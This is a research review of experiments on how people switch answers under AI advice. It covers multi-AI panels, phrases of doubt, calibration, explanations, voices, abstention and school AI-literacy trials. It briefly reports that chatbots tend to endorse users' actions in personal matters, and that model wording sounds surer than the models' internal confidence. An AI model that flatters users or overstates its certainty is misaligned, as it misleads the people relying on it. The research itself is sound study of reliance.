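Tsuchiya and Baba studied what happens when several AIs give advice on the same question. They recruited 348 adults in Japan, with an average age of about 45, and asked each to make 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether a person in an American census earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again.

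Participants made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each with a short explanation, and then predicted again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right on 70% of cases, and GPT-4o put the model's reasons into words. Participants' first predictions were right 64% of the time.

| Task | Number of AIs | Harmful switches | Helpful switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 51% | 59% |
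| | 3 | 62% | 65% |
| | 5 | 49% | 69% |
| Reoffending | 1 | 27% | 36% |
| | 3 | 32% | 43% |
| | 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Dating | 1 | 44% | 42% |
| | 3 | 42% | 48% |
| | 5 | 39% | 40% |

For panels of three and five, the table shows switches to the majority's answer. Switching did not differ significantly between panel sizes, so adding AIs did not in itself make people more likely to switch. In two of the tasks, final predictions were somewhat better with three AIs than with one, with accuracy for income rising from 70.6% to 73.7%. Using five AIs did not improve predictions further.

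The task mattered more. People facing a single AI gave up about half of their correct predictions about income but only about a quarter of those about reoffending. Tsuchiya and Baba had reminded participants in the reoffending task of its real-world significance, and one participant commented, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility". The income task may also have looked more like the kind of calculation people expect machines to do well.

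### When the AIs disagree with each other

Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect than its size. These are the results for panels of three:

| Task | Panel | Harmful switches | Helpful switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 79% | 90% |
| | Split 2–1 | 40% | 46% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 58% | 54% |
| | Split 2–1 | 25% | 31% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 68% | 59% |
| | Split 2–1 | 35% | 37% |

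Each question had two possible answers, so when the majority was wrong, a dissenting AI was right and agreed with anyone whose first answer was correct. This resembles Asch's experiment with an ally. People gave up a correct answer about half as often when the panel included a dissenter, and the difference was significant in all three tasks.

A dissenting AI made people keep their own answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. Helpful switches also fell, by 22 to 44 points. When people had disagreed with the majority, their final predictions were no more accurate with a split panel than with a unanimous one, and for income they were slightly less accurate (51% against 57%).

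The evidence from panels of five is weaker.

| Task | Harmful switches, 5–0 | Harmful switches, 4–1 | Harmful switches, 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80% | 49% | 32% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 50% | 16% |
| Dating | 56% | 38% | 33% |

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that even one dissenting AI reduces the pressure to conform. In two of the tasks, a lone dissenter among five significantly reduced switching overall, for example from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task. But among people whose first answer was right, the dissenter had no significant effect in any task, and in the reoffending task they switched more often with a dissenter than without one. The rates of switching from a right answer to a wrong one are very imprecise because a unanimous panel was seldom wrong. In the reoffending task, these rates vary between participants about as much as they would if each person had seen only one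 such case.

The researchers also didn't decide which cases would split the panel. Models tend to disagree on harder cases, so some of the difference between unanimous and divided panels may come from how hard the cases were.

### How much a unanimous panel should count

Following a unanimous panel can be good judgement. Suppose that a person is right 64% of the time, each AI is right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. When the person disagrees with three AIs that agree, the chance that the AIs are right is

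0.36 × 0.7³ / (0.36 × 0.7³ + 0.64 × 0.3³) = 0.88.

When five AIs agree, they are right 97% of the time. When three AIs split 2–1, the dissenter cancels out one of the other two, so the majority is right 57% of the time, the same as a single AI. On these assumptions, people have good reason to defer more often to a unanimous panel.

The errors were far from independent, however, because the models came from a single system trained on the same data. In the income results, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel of three switched 84% of the time and ended up right 57% of the time. The panel was therefore right in at most 73% of these disagreements (the 57%, plus the 16% in which people refused to switch, if the panel was right in all of those). The same calculation for panels of five gives at most 68%, far below 97%. People treated five agreeing AIs as much better evidence than one, although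 they were little better.

Chatbots from different companies may also share errors, since they learn from much of the same text. If they can read each other's answers, their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 language models a unanimous wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to that answer in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% when told to reason first.

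Tsuchiya and Baba think their participants had both motives for conforming, but there is little evidence for the normative one. Participants rated the pressure they felt from the AIs at between 1.1 and 1.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers also gave some of the three-AI panels human faces, names and a conversational style, which should matter if people want a group's approval. These features had no significant effect on switching in any task, although one participant complained that an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy".

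### What people say and what they write

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) compared public and private answers more directly. They gave 165 adults in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. In the human group, each participant joined a video call with six confederates, most of whom answered before the participant did. On 12 of the dilemmas, the confederates all chose an answer that most people would reject.

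Two other groups heard the same answers from what they believed was an AI. In fact, a hidden assistant was playing recordings of a robotic voice. One group heard only the AI's choice, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. After hearing the others or the AI, all participants answered aloud and then wrote their answer on a private form.

In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote. The figure was 2.6% for people who heard the AI's reasons and 0.8% for those who heard only its choice.

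People who say one thing and write another have probably not changed their minds, so most of the agreement in the human group seems to have been only outward. In interviews afterwards, members of this group described anxiety and fear of judgement. One participant who had heard the AI give no reasons explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

The 0.8% is weak evidence about belief, because that group mostly ignored the AI and so had little agreement that could have been insincere. The 2.6% is more informative. Venerina and colleagues report that the AI with reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did, yet the people who followed the AI wrote down the same answers they had said aloud, so they seem to have believed them. Some said in interviews that the AI had made the problem clearer and that the decision was still their own.

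This conclusion depends on people having followed the AI that gave reasons, which is difficult to verify. The researchers measured conformity with an index and did not report how many answers matched the AI's. They describe a low score both as closeness to answers derived from the control group and as a sign of conformity, but the scripted answers were supposed to contradict the control group's. If the index doesn't measure agreement with the AI, the 2.6% could mean that this group, too, mostly kept its own views.

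Writing the same answer a moment later is also a weak test of belief, because people like to be consistent. A better test would be to ask the question again some days later, without the AI. Still, the results fit the other evidence on why people conform. Adults ignored robots when the correct line was obvious, and giving AI advisers human faces did not make them more influential. People who follow a machine probably do so because they think it is right. For a learner, this is worse than just going along in public, because the learner no longer privately believes the correct answer.

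### Questions without a right answer

A 2026 University of Michigan experiment with 482 adults found less sign of influence. Disagreement from an AI about personal dilemmas did not significantly lower people's confidence.

One possible reason is that these dilemmas have no right answer. Informational conformity requires a belief that the other side knows better, and an AI does not obviously know better on a question about someone's own life. Consistent with this, Tsuchiya and Baba cite a study of opinions on social issues in which participants did not take agreement among several AIs as a sign that the AIs were reliable.

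Other evidence makes this explanation look incomplete. The moral dilemmas used in Moscow also had no agreed answer, yet an AI that gave reasons apparently changed people's choices. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds, either posing as a person or identifying itself as an AI. Tomaino's example is a disagreement over whether morning or evening exercise is better. People argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to an AI.

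Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade. Arguing strengthens a person's existing view, because it makes them think of more reasons for it. Participants argued more when he and his colleague told them that the AI could be persuaded, and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants received a single message they could not answer.

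Human groups can also change what people say on matters of opinion. After the line task, Franzen and Mader asked their students five political questions. 72% of students agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. The students answered aloud, so some of this difference probably came from students saying things they didn't believe.

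The Michigan result may be due more to participants deciding about their own lives. People making such decisions know things that the AI doesn't, and they have to live with the outcome. Neither is true when the question is about a stranger's income or an imaginary runaway trolley. Chatbots also tend to take the user's side in personal matters. Cheng (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, so users may be unsure how to interpret one that disagrees.

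The measures also differ, since the Michigan finding concerns confidence and most of the other experiments counted changed answers. A non-significant fall also doesn't prove that there was no fall. A better test would use the same AI and the same people, and vary only whether the question had an answer that someone could look up. Homework questions usually do, and pupils have good reason to think a chatbot knows the answer, so the Michigan result offers little reassurance about homework questions.

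## How sure the AI sounds and what reasons it gives

A chatbot can give the same wrong answer hesitantly or confidently, with or without reasons. If the confidence itself makes people defer, a more hesitant chatbot should mislead fewer people. Researchers have tested this by keeping the answer fixed and changing only how the AI presents it.

### Phrases of doubt

The phrase that introduces an AI's answer can have a large effect on whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people in a trivia exercise relied on an AI's answer after each of several dozen phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I would answer it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

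A real chatbot's reply gives people more information than a phrase does. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) added expressions of doubt to full replies. They asked 404 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. In this group, 114 people worked without an AI. The rest saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four.

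For two of the groups, half of the AI's replies, chosen at random, began with a phrase expressing doubt instead of a plain "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person phrases, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The rest of each reply was identical.

| Group and wording | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gave the AI's answer when it was right |
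|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35% | 78% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 67% | 89% |
| First-person group, plain reply | 56% | 92% |
| First-person group, doubtful reply | 48% | 89% |
| Impersonal group, plain reply | 67% | 95% |
| Impersonal group, doubtful reply | 52% | 83% |

Doubt expressed in the first person lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 8 points and with right answers by 3. Impersonal doubt lowered agreement with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones, by about 12 and 15 points respectively. This breakdown was exploratory, and its figures come from several statistical models, so comparisons between groups are rough.

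Over all eight questions, people in the first-person group were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those whose AI never expressed doubt. The impersonal group's score of 67.9% was not a significant improvement. The first-person group also seems to have resisted wrong answers better when the AI stated them plainly. Seeing the AI express doubt on some questions may have made them more careful on all of them.

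The two kinds of phrase also led people to explain the AI's doubt differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. Someone who blames the question instead may assume that no other source would answer it better.

Doubt seems to have worked partly because it led people to check the answers. People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of the replies that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. Nearly everyone in the group without the AI searched, and that group scored highest, at 74.2%. When the AI was wrong and never expressed doubt, people lost about half of the right answers they would have given without it. With first-person doubt, they lost about a fifth.

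The figures for wrong answers are adoption rates. Kim and colleagues did not ask for initial answers because they had chosen questions they did not expect people to be able to answer alone.

### A neutral tone is persuasive enough

People defer less to an AI that sounds unsure, but they may not defer much more to one that sounds emphatic. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 American adults to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's reply. They compared three versions of the same replies: hedged, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", neutral, and emphatic, with words such as "undoubtedly".

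The odds that people would change sides were about twice as high after a neutral reply as after a hedged one. They were not significantly higher after an emphatic reply than after a hedged one. On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged reply, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. The researchers compared the neutral and emphatic replies with the hedged ones but not with each other, so it isn't clear that emphatic replies persuade people less than neutral ones.

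This seems to conflict with the trivia exercise, in which "I am certain it's" was much more persuasive than "I would answer it's". But the replies in Wu and colleagues' experiment also included facts and sources, which may have mattered more than emphatic wording. More facts, statistics and citations made people more likely to change sides.

The neutral tone was also the language model's default when the researchers generated the replies. An ordinary chatbot can therefore be persuasive without sounding especially certain, so a rule against words like "undoubtedly" would probably achieve little.

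In the experiment, the AI was always right on the factual claims, and people's accuracy on them rose from 63% to 80% after they read its replies. When a hedged reply failed to persuade someone on these claims, that person missed a helpful switch. Across facts and opinions, people moved away from the AI's position after 22.7% of hedged replies, compared with about 17.5% of the others. Because the AI made no factual errors, the experiment can't show whether hedging also prevents harmful switches.

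### The model's confidence and the user's

A language model's wording can hide useful information about how likely its answer is to be right. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Users normally see only the text, not this probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost in the text.

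Researchers showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs, while the confidence of people who read the models' usual explanations was higher for the right answer in only 59% to 60%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

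Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but their ratings picked out the right answer in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with the briefest replies. How thorough a chatbot's answer looks is therefore a poor guide for pupils to whether it is right.

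Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's text sounds surer than its internal confidence warrants. First, developers train models on people's preferences among replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Second, a model writes its explanation after committing to an answer, so the explanation may be whatever text best fits that answer.

The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the phrase happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

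However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. People gave the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They had some sense of which answers to distrust but did not know enough to choose better ones.

A student who has already worked out the right answer can benefit more from a warning, because it gives them a reason to keep that answer. Matching the wording to the model's confidence might therefore prevent harmful switches, even though it did not help these participants. Neither this experiment nor those by Kim and colleagues and Wu and colleagues measured the harmful switch rate both when the AI expressed doubt and when it did not.

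Showing uncertainty in more detail can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions and an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole reply, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. A comparison group saw no sign of uncertainty.

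People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more than the comparison group did. The scores for each step did not increase agreement, but they led people to do less of their own checking, such as searching the web or opening the links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The shading was based on how probable each word was when the model generated it. This probability mainly reflects how predictable the wording is, and a fluent false statement can have very predictable wording. Readers may have taken a mostly unshaded reply as a sign that its claims were sound. The scores for each step may have discouraged readers from checking the steps because the scores looked like the result of a check.

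### Explanations and switching

Spillner and colleagues recorded people's initial answers in their study of dropout predictions, so the study can show how explanations affect switches to both right and wrong answers. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. People were therefore somewhat selective, but this doesn't prove that explanations helped them. They may have been less sure of their wrong answers, and some of them saw no explanation.

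The AI's advice came in four versions. One had no explanation, and the other three showed which facts about the student had influenced the prediction, by highlighting them in the data table, drawing a bar chart or describing them in text. The bar charts and text made people more likely to switch, while highlighting had no clear effect.

| Participants | Harmful switches | Helpful switches |
|---|---|---|
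| New to AI, all versions | 40.2% | 51.0% |
| Experienced with AI, all versions | 32.3% | 47.1% |
| New to AI, text | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Experienced with AI, text | 36.9% | 51.1% |
| Experienced with AI, bar chart | 59.0% | 53.0% |

Among people new to AI, text explanations were almost as persuasive when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced users did better with text, but bar charts led them to abandon right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. Overall, they abandoned both right and wrong answers less often than newcomers did, which looks more like general scepticism than skill at spotting errors.

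The figures for newcomers are imprecise. The overall averages suggest that only about a fifth of the cases came from people new to AI, so the 73.3% probably represents about 15 people. The comparison between explanation types is also flawed, because the researchers tested the text and bar charts in a later round than the other versions, with a different AI system. That system was equally accurate overall, but it may have been wrong about different students, and some errors are easier to spot than others.

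Participants made 44.8% of their final decisions in under five seconds, so many can't have studied the explanations closely. In the later round, the researchers gave participants one explanation with a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% missed it. The instruction was easier to miss because the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that case, and people spent only about half as long on advice that agreed with them. Still, the presence of an explanation may be partly what persuades people, regardless of its content.

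In experiments, students who saw misleading medical explanations usually chose the diagnosis those explanations supported, and Jones and colleagues changed far more minds with a conversation than with a bare hint. Asking a chatbot for its reasons therefore does little to protect a learner who can't check them.

### Human-like and machine-like voices

When a chatbot speaks aloud, its tone of voice could also affect how much people trust it. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people, most of them under 35, to diagnose patients from short descriptions of their symptoms. Participants chose one of three diagnoses, heard a recommendation with a short explanation, and chose again. Each person heard some recommendations in an expressive, human-like voice and others in a flat, machine-like one.

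People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. The AI's voice made no detectable difference, although participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the 45.7% doesn't show how often people switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

The two voices got the same ratings for competence. The experiments on group pressure suggest that people follow an AI because they think it knows more than they do. If so, warmth should matter less than apparent competence, which would explain the result.

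But the human-like voice had audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm" (the experiment was in German). Hesitation can make a speaker sound less sure, which may have cancelled out the benefit of a warmer voice. The estimate of the voice's effect on switching is also very imprecise. A better test of assurance would compare the same human-like voice with and without hesitations.

People who switched to the AI's diagnosis were 0.24 points more confident in it, on a seven-point scale, than they had been in their own, so they did not seem to feel they were taking a risk. Those who kept their own diagnosis despite the AI's disagreement became 0.36 points less confident in it.

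### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI could give no answer when it is likely to be wrong, instead of expressing doubt. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's response to the advice the AI does give. They had 455 adults make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice.

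One group had an AI that advised on every decision. The researchers told the other group that their AI would advise only when it judged that its input would help. On two of the first six decisions, this AI displayed "No advice available." The researchers picked these two decisions at random, so the missing advice did not depend on how sure the AI was. On the last two decisions, both groups received the same kind of advice, which always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen.

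| Participants | Accepted advice from the AI that always advised | Accepted advice from the AI that sometimes held back |
|---|---|---|
| Considered themselves expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Did not consider themselves expert | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between experts and non-experts was significant, although the fall among non-experts was small enough to be due to chance. "Experts" were participants who scored high on a short questionnaire about financial skill. How often participants chose well before seeing advice did not predict how they responded to the AI's silence, so their opinion of their own ability seems to have mattered more than their actual ability.

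Holding back advice seems to have stopped these self-described experts from losing interest in it. When their first choice was poor, those whose AI always advised accepted 57% of its recommendations early on and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes held back accepted 61% before it first did so and 67% afterwards.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. Someone who trusts their own judgement has to weigh every recommendation against it, and an occasional silence gives them a rest. The self-described experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes made no recommendation. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 points by which acceptance rose. They found no sign that silence made people more confident in the AI's recommendations.

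The AI never recommended a poor option, so the experiment could not show people making harmful switches on its advice. Self-described experts made good final choices more often when they accepted more of the advice. If the AI were sometimes wrong, the same willingness to accept advice could lead them to abandon more right answers. Most learners are probably more like the participants who did not consider themselves experts, and those participants did not accept more advice when the AI held back.

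### Doubt has to track error

Kim and colleagues added doubt to the AI's answers at random, so people couldn't use it to tell which answers were wrong. It still improved people's accuracy, because the AI was wrong half the time and almost any reason to be wary of it helped. Most chatbots are more accurate than that, at least on schoolwork.

The results for first-person doubt show how much this matters. Each doubtful phrase lowered agreement by 8.4 points if the answer was wrong and 3.0 points if it was right. If an AI is right with probability q and expresses doubt at random, doubt improves accuracy only when

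(1 − q) × 8.4 > q × 3.0,

which means when q is below about 74%. For impersonal phrases, the limit is about 57%. If people react in the same way to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, it has to be at least 3.2 times as likely to express doubt on a wrong answer as on a right one. Otherwise, the doubt costs people more right answers than it saves.

Chatbots' ordinary wording may not meet this standard. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that language models tend to sound decisive and hedge little. When models gave their confidence as a number, it averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. If a chatbot sounds equally sure of everything, a student can't use its confidence to judge whether to give up an answer.

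The internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured is more informative. In their best model, confidence was higher for the right answer in 78% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, a chatbot could express doubt on 10% of its right answers and about 42% of its wrong ones. That ratio of 4.2 is high enough for the doubt to help, but only slightly. Over 100 questions, 10 of which the AI gets wrong, the doubt would save learners about 0.35 right answers and lose them 0.27.

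Newer models may be better at detecting their own errors. People might also take an AI's expressions of doubt more seriously if they learned that these were reliable warnings, but the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that learning this would require feedback on which answers were correct.

An AI that sometimes withholds answers also needs to do so more often when they are wrong. Withholding an answer prevents a harmful switch on that question, but people may then accept more of the answers the AI does give. Self-described experts accepted about 1.4 times as much advice from the AI that sometimes withheld answers. If that increase applied equally to right and wrong advice, the AI would have to withhold at least 28% of its wrong answers to keep these people from accepting more wrong answers in total. Withholding a quarter of all answers at random would not be enough.

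## Teaching pupils how chatbots fail: trials in Estonia and France

If a chatbot sounds about the same whether it is right or wrong, pupils have to judge its answers for themselves. AI literacy teaching aims to help by explaining how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check them. Two school trials of this teaching had different results. In Estonia, a short text about ChatGPT's failings did not clearly reduce how often pupils accepted its wrong answers, and made them reject more of its right ones. In France, pupils who attended a two-hour workshop questioned a chatbot more often and did slightly better on science problems.

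### A short text in Estonia

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) studied 36 pupils in their last year of school, aged 18 or 19. They randomly assigned each pupil one of two texts to read. The 17 pupils in the control group read a brief introduction to what ChatGPT can do. The other 19 read the same introduction, followed by an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts the next word, advice on writing prompts and a long section on its failings. Screenshots showed real mistakes, including one that described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one.

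Everyone then worked through eight puzzles from a maths competition for seventh- and eighth-graders. Each puzzle appeared above a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. GPT-4o had made these mistakes when the researchers asked it to solve the puzzles correctly, so they resemble mistakes a pupil might meet in ordinary use.

In one puzzle, Emma, Ivi, Rita and Siiri are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, in some order. Siiri's and Emma's ages add up to a multiple of 5, and so do Siiri's and Rita's. What do Siiri's and Ivi's ages add up to? The only pairs that make a multiple of 5 are 3 + 12 and 8 + 12. Siiri is in both pairs, so she must be 12. That leaves 14 for Ivi, so the answer is 26.

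ChatGPT ruled out 12 for no good reason and gave Siiri's age as 14. It then gave another girl's age as 6, which isn't on the list, and changed it to 8 without explanation. Its solution depends on 26 and 22 being multiples of 5. Anyone who read it closely could have seen it was wrong, but 21 of the 36 pupils accepted it.

Across the four puzzles with wrong solutions, pupils accepted ChatGPT's answer 52.1% of the time. This adoption rate doesn't show how often pupils gave up a correct answer of their own, because Puppart and Aru did not record initial answers. They showed the puzzle and the solution together and asked, "Do you use ChatGPT's recommendation?" Pupils who said no then chose from four other answers.

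Most of the pupils who accepted a wrong solution had probably not worked out the right answer themselves. Pupils rejected ChatGPT's wrong solutions 69 times, and in 22 of those cases (32%) they then chose the right answer. Guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time. If the pupils who accepted wrong solutions were no better at the puzzles than those who rejected them, at most about a third of the acceptances replaced a right answer. The ages puzzle was an exception, because 10 of the 15 pupils who rejected ChatGPT's solution solved it.

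| | Control text | Text on ChatGPT's failings |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong solutions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right solutions | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in accepted wrong solutions could easily be due to chance. With so few pupils, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. So the trial doesn't show that the text failed to help, although the paper's title suggests it does. The rise in rejected right solutions was statistically significant, but its size is also very uncertain.

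Rejecting a right solution did more harm here than it would in ordinary schoolwork. The researchers left ChatGPT's answer out of the four options, so a pupil who rejected a right solution could no longer get the puzzle right. At the average rates, each pupil given the longer text lost about 0.7 right answers by rejecting more right solutions, and would have gained only about 0.1 by rejecting more wrong ones, since pupils seldom found the right answer afterwards.

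The researchers also excluded five pupils who read the longer text in under 30 seconds. This left the group with its more conscientious readers, who may already have been more inclined to question ChatGPT.

### A two-hour workshop in France

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) worked with pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school. A workshop covered how chatbots generate text and why they make things up, show bias or tell users what they want to hear. Pupils also practised giving a chatbot enough context, asking follow-up questions and checking whether its replies were plausible and consistent.

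Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop spent up to 90 minutes on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The problems were on paper, so pupils could not paste them into the chat. Each came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts contained the details the chatbot needed, and half were deliberately too vague. Pupils used the suggested prompt or wrote their own, rated the reply, asked more questions if they wished and wrote an answer in their own words.

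| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague suggested prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in follow-up questions is the clearest result. Workshop pupils asked about twice as many as the control group after vague prompts, but no more after good ones. Their follow-ups also seem to have been more useful. Asking one was associated with a gain of about five points out of 20 among workshop pupils, but with no such gain in the control group. Pupils chose when to ask, so some of the gain may be due to differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

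The evidence on judging replies is less direct. Both groups judged the chatbot's replies more accurately after good prompts than after vague ones, and this gap was larger among pupils who had attended the workshop. But good prompts mostly produced better replies, so much of the improvement may have come from recognising right answers. Pupils need to recognise wrong answers to avoid abandoning their own correct ones for them.

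The 1.1-point gain in the final score is small and uncertain. Clerc and colleagues found it significant with a test that ranks pupils' scores (p = .040). But a simple comparison of the averages gives a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, so the true gain could be zero.

Clerc and colleagues also do not say how they assigned pupils to the workshop and control groups. If they did not do so at random, one group may have been better at science from the start, and that difference would look like an effect of the workshop. If they assigned whole classes, the true margin of error would be wider still, because pupils in a class share teachers and lessons.

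The trial also lost many pupils. Of the 162 who began, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 did not finish all six problems. The 27 absences may matter less than it seems, since a control pupil who was absent on the test day would not have been counted at all. But workshop pupils had to attend on two days and control pupils on only one, so the workshop group may have ended up with more regular attenders.

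The trial did not measure harmful switches. Before using the chatbot, pupils rated how confident they were that they knew the answer, but they did not write it down.

### Distrust or discernment

Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that requires the ability to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. A pupil can distrust chatbots in general without being able to do either. A pupil who rejects half of a chatbot's advice, whether right or wrong, will abandon fewer correct answers for wrong ones, but will also correct fewer mistakes.

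Puppart and Aru doubt that their text caused general distrust, because distrust should also have made pupils accept fewer wrong solutions. But acceptance of wrong solutions did fall, by seven points, and the trial was too small to show that this differed from the 18-point fall for right solutions. Results like these would be unsurprising if the text had lowered acceptance of every solution by about 12 points.

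The time pupils took to decide also fits this explanation. Pupils who took longer accepted fewer wrong solutions, but those who took longer over the right solutions also rejected more of them. Puppart and Aru interpret the first result as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking, but the second suggests that slower pupils were harder to convince in general. The text did not make pupils noticeably slower.

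The French results are more encouraging but mixed. Workshop pupils accepted fewer suggested prompts overall, and the trial could not show that they had become better at telling good prompts from vague ones. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly taught pupils what to do once they noticed a problem. The pupils' selective use of follow-up questions supports this, as does the lack of a reliable change in their answers to a questionnaire on attitudes to AI, including trust.

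General distrust has also been a problem in lessons on misinformation. Martini, Floris and colleagues, in *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, showed video lessons of about 20 minutes to classes in northern Italy, then asked pupils to judge Instagram posts about science. The trial involved 2,288 pupils, far more than either chatbot trial. None of the three lessons improved pupils' ability to tell sound posts from unsound ones. A lesson on the tricks used in misleading posts made pupils more sceptical of everything, including valid science. A lesson on checking sources in other browser tabs helped indirectly, but only for the few pupils who then checked sources this way.

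*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) shows how the same problem can arise with AI advice. In the experiment, 400 American adults gave initial answers to difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test, then saw advice that was right or wrong at random. The experiment compared ordinary advice with three versions meant to make people think harder.

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
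|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Argument only, with no stated answer | 58% | 37% |

The last column includes people who exchanged one wrong answer for another, so its figures are not rates of harmful switching. Highlighting and withholding the stated answer significantly reduced switches to wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced switches to right advice, but that reduction could be due to chance.

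The one-sentence reminder did best. It significantly improved the ratio between the two kinds of switch, but not when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

### What blanket distrust costs

Suppose a pupil answers 1,000 two-option questions alone and gets 60% right. A chatbot gets 90% right, and its errors are independent of the pupil's. The two disagree on 420 questions, and the chatbot is right on 360 of these and the pupil on 60.

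Before any teaching, the pupil makes a harmful switch in 50% of the cases where one is possible and a helpful switch in 70%. The pupil therefore loses 30 right answers and gains 252, for a final score of 600 − 30 + 252 = 822.

Suppose a lesson makes the pupil distrust everything the chatbot says, and the rates of harmful and helpful switches both halve. The pupil keeps 15 right answers that harmful switches would have lost, but misses 126 that helpful switches would have gained, so the score falls by 111 to 711.

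A lesson that halved harmful switches without affecting helpful ones would raise the score to 837. The table shows the same calculation for a chatbot that is right only half the time.

| | Chatbot right 90% of the time | Chatbot right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 82.2% | 59.0% |
| After a lesson that halves both kinds of switch | 71.1% | 59.5% |
| After a lesson that halves only harmful switches | 83.7% | 66.5% |

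With these switching rates, blanket distrust raises the pupil's score only if the chatbot is right less than about 52% of the time. If a trial reported only how often people follow wrong advice, the lesson in distrust would look like a success even if it lowered scores.

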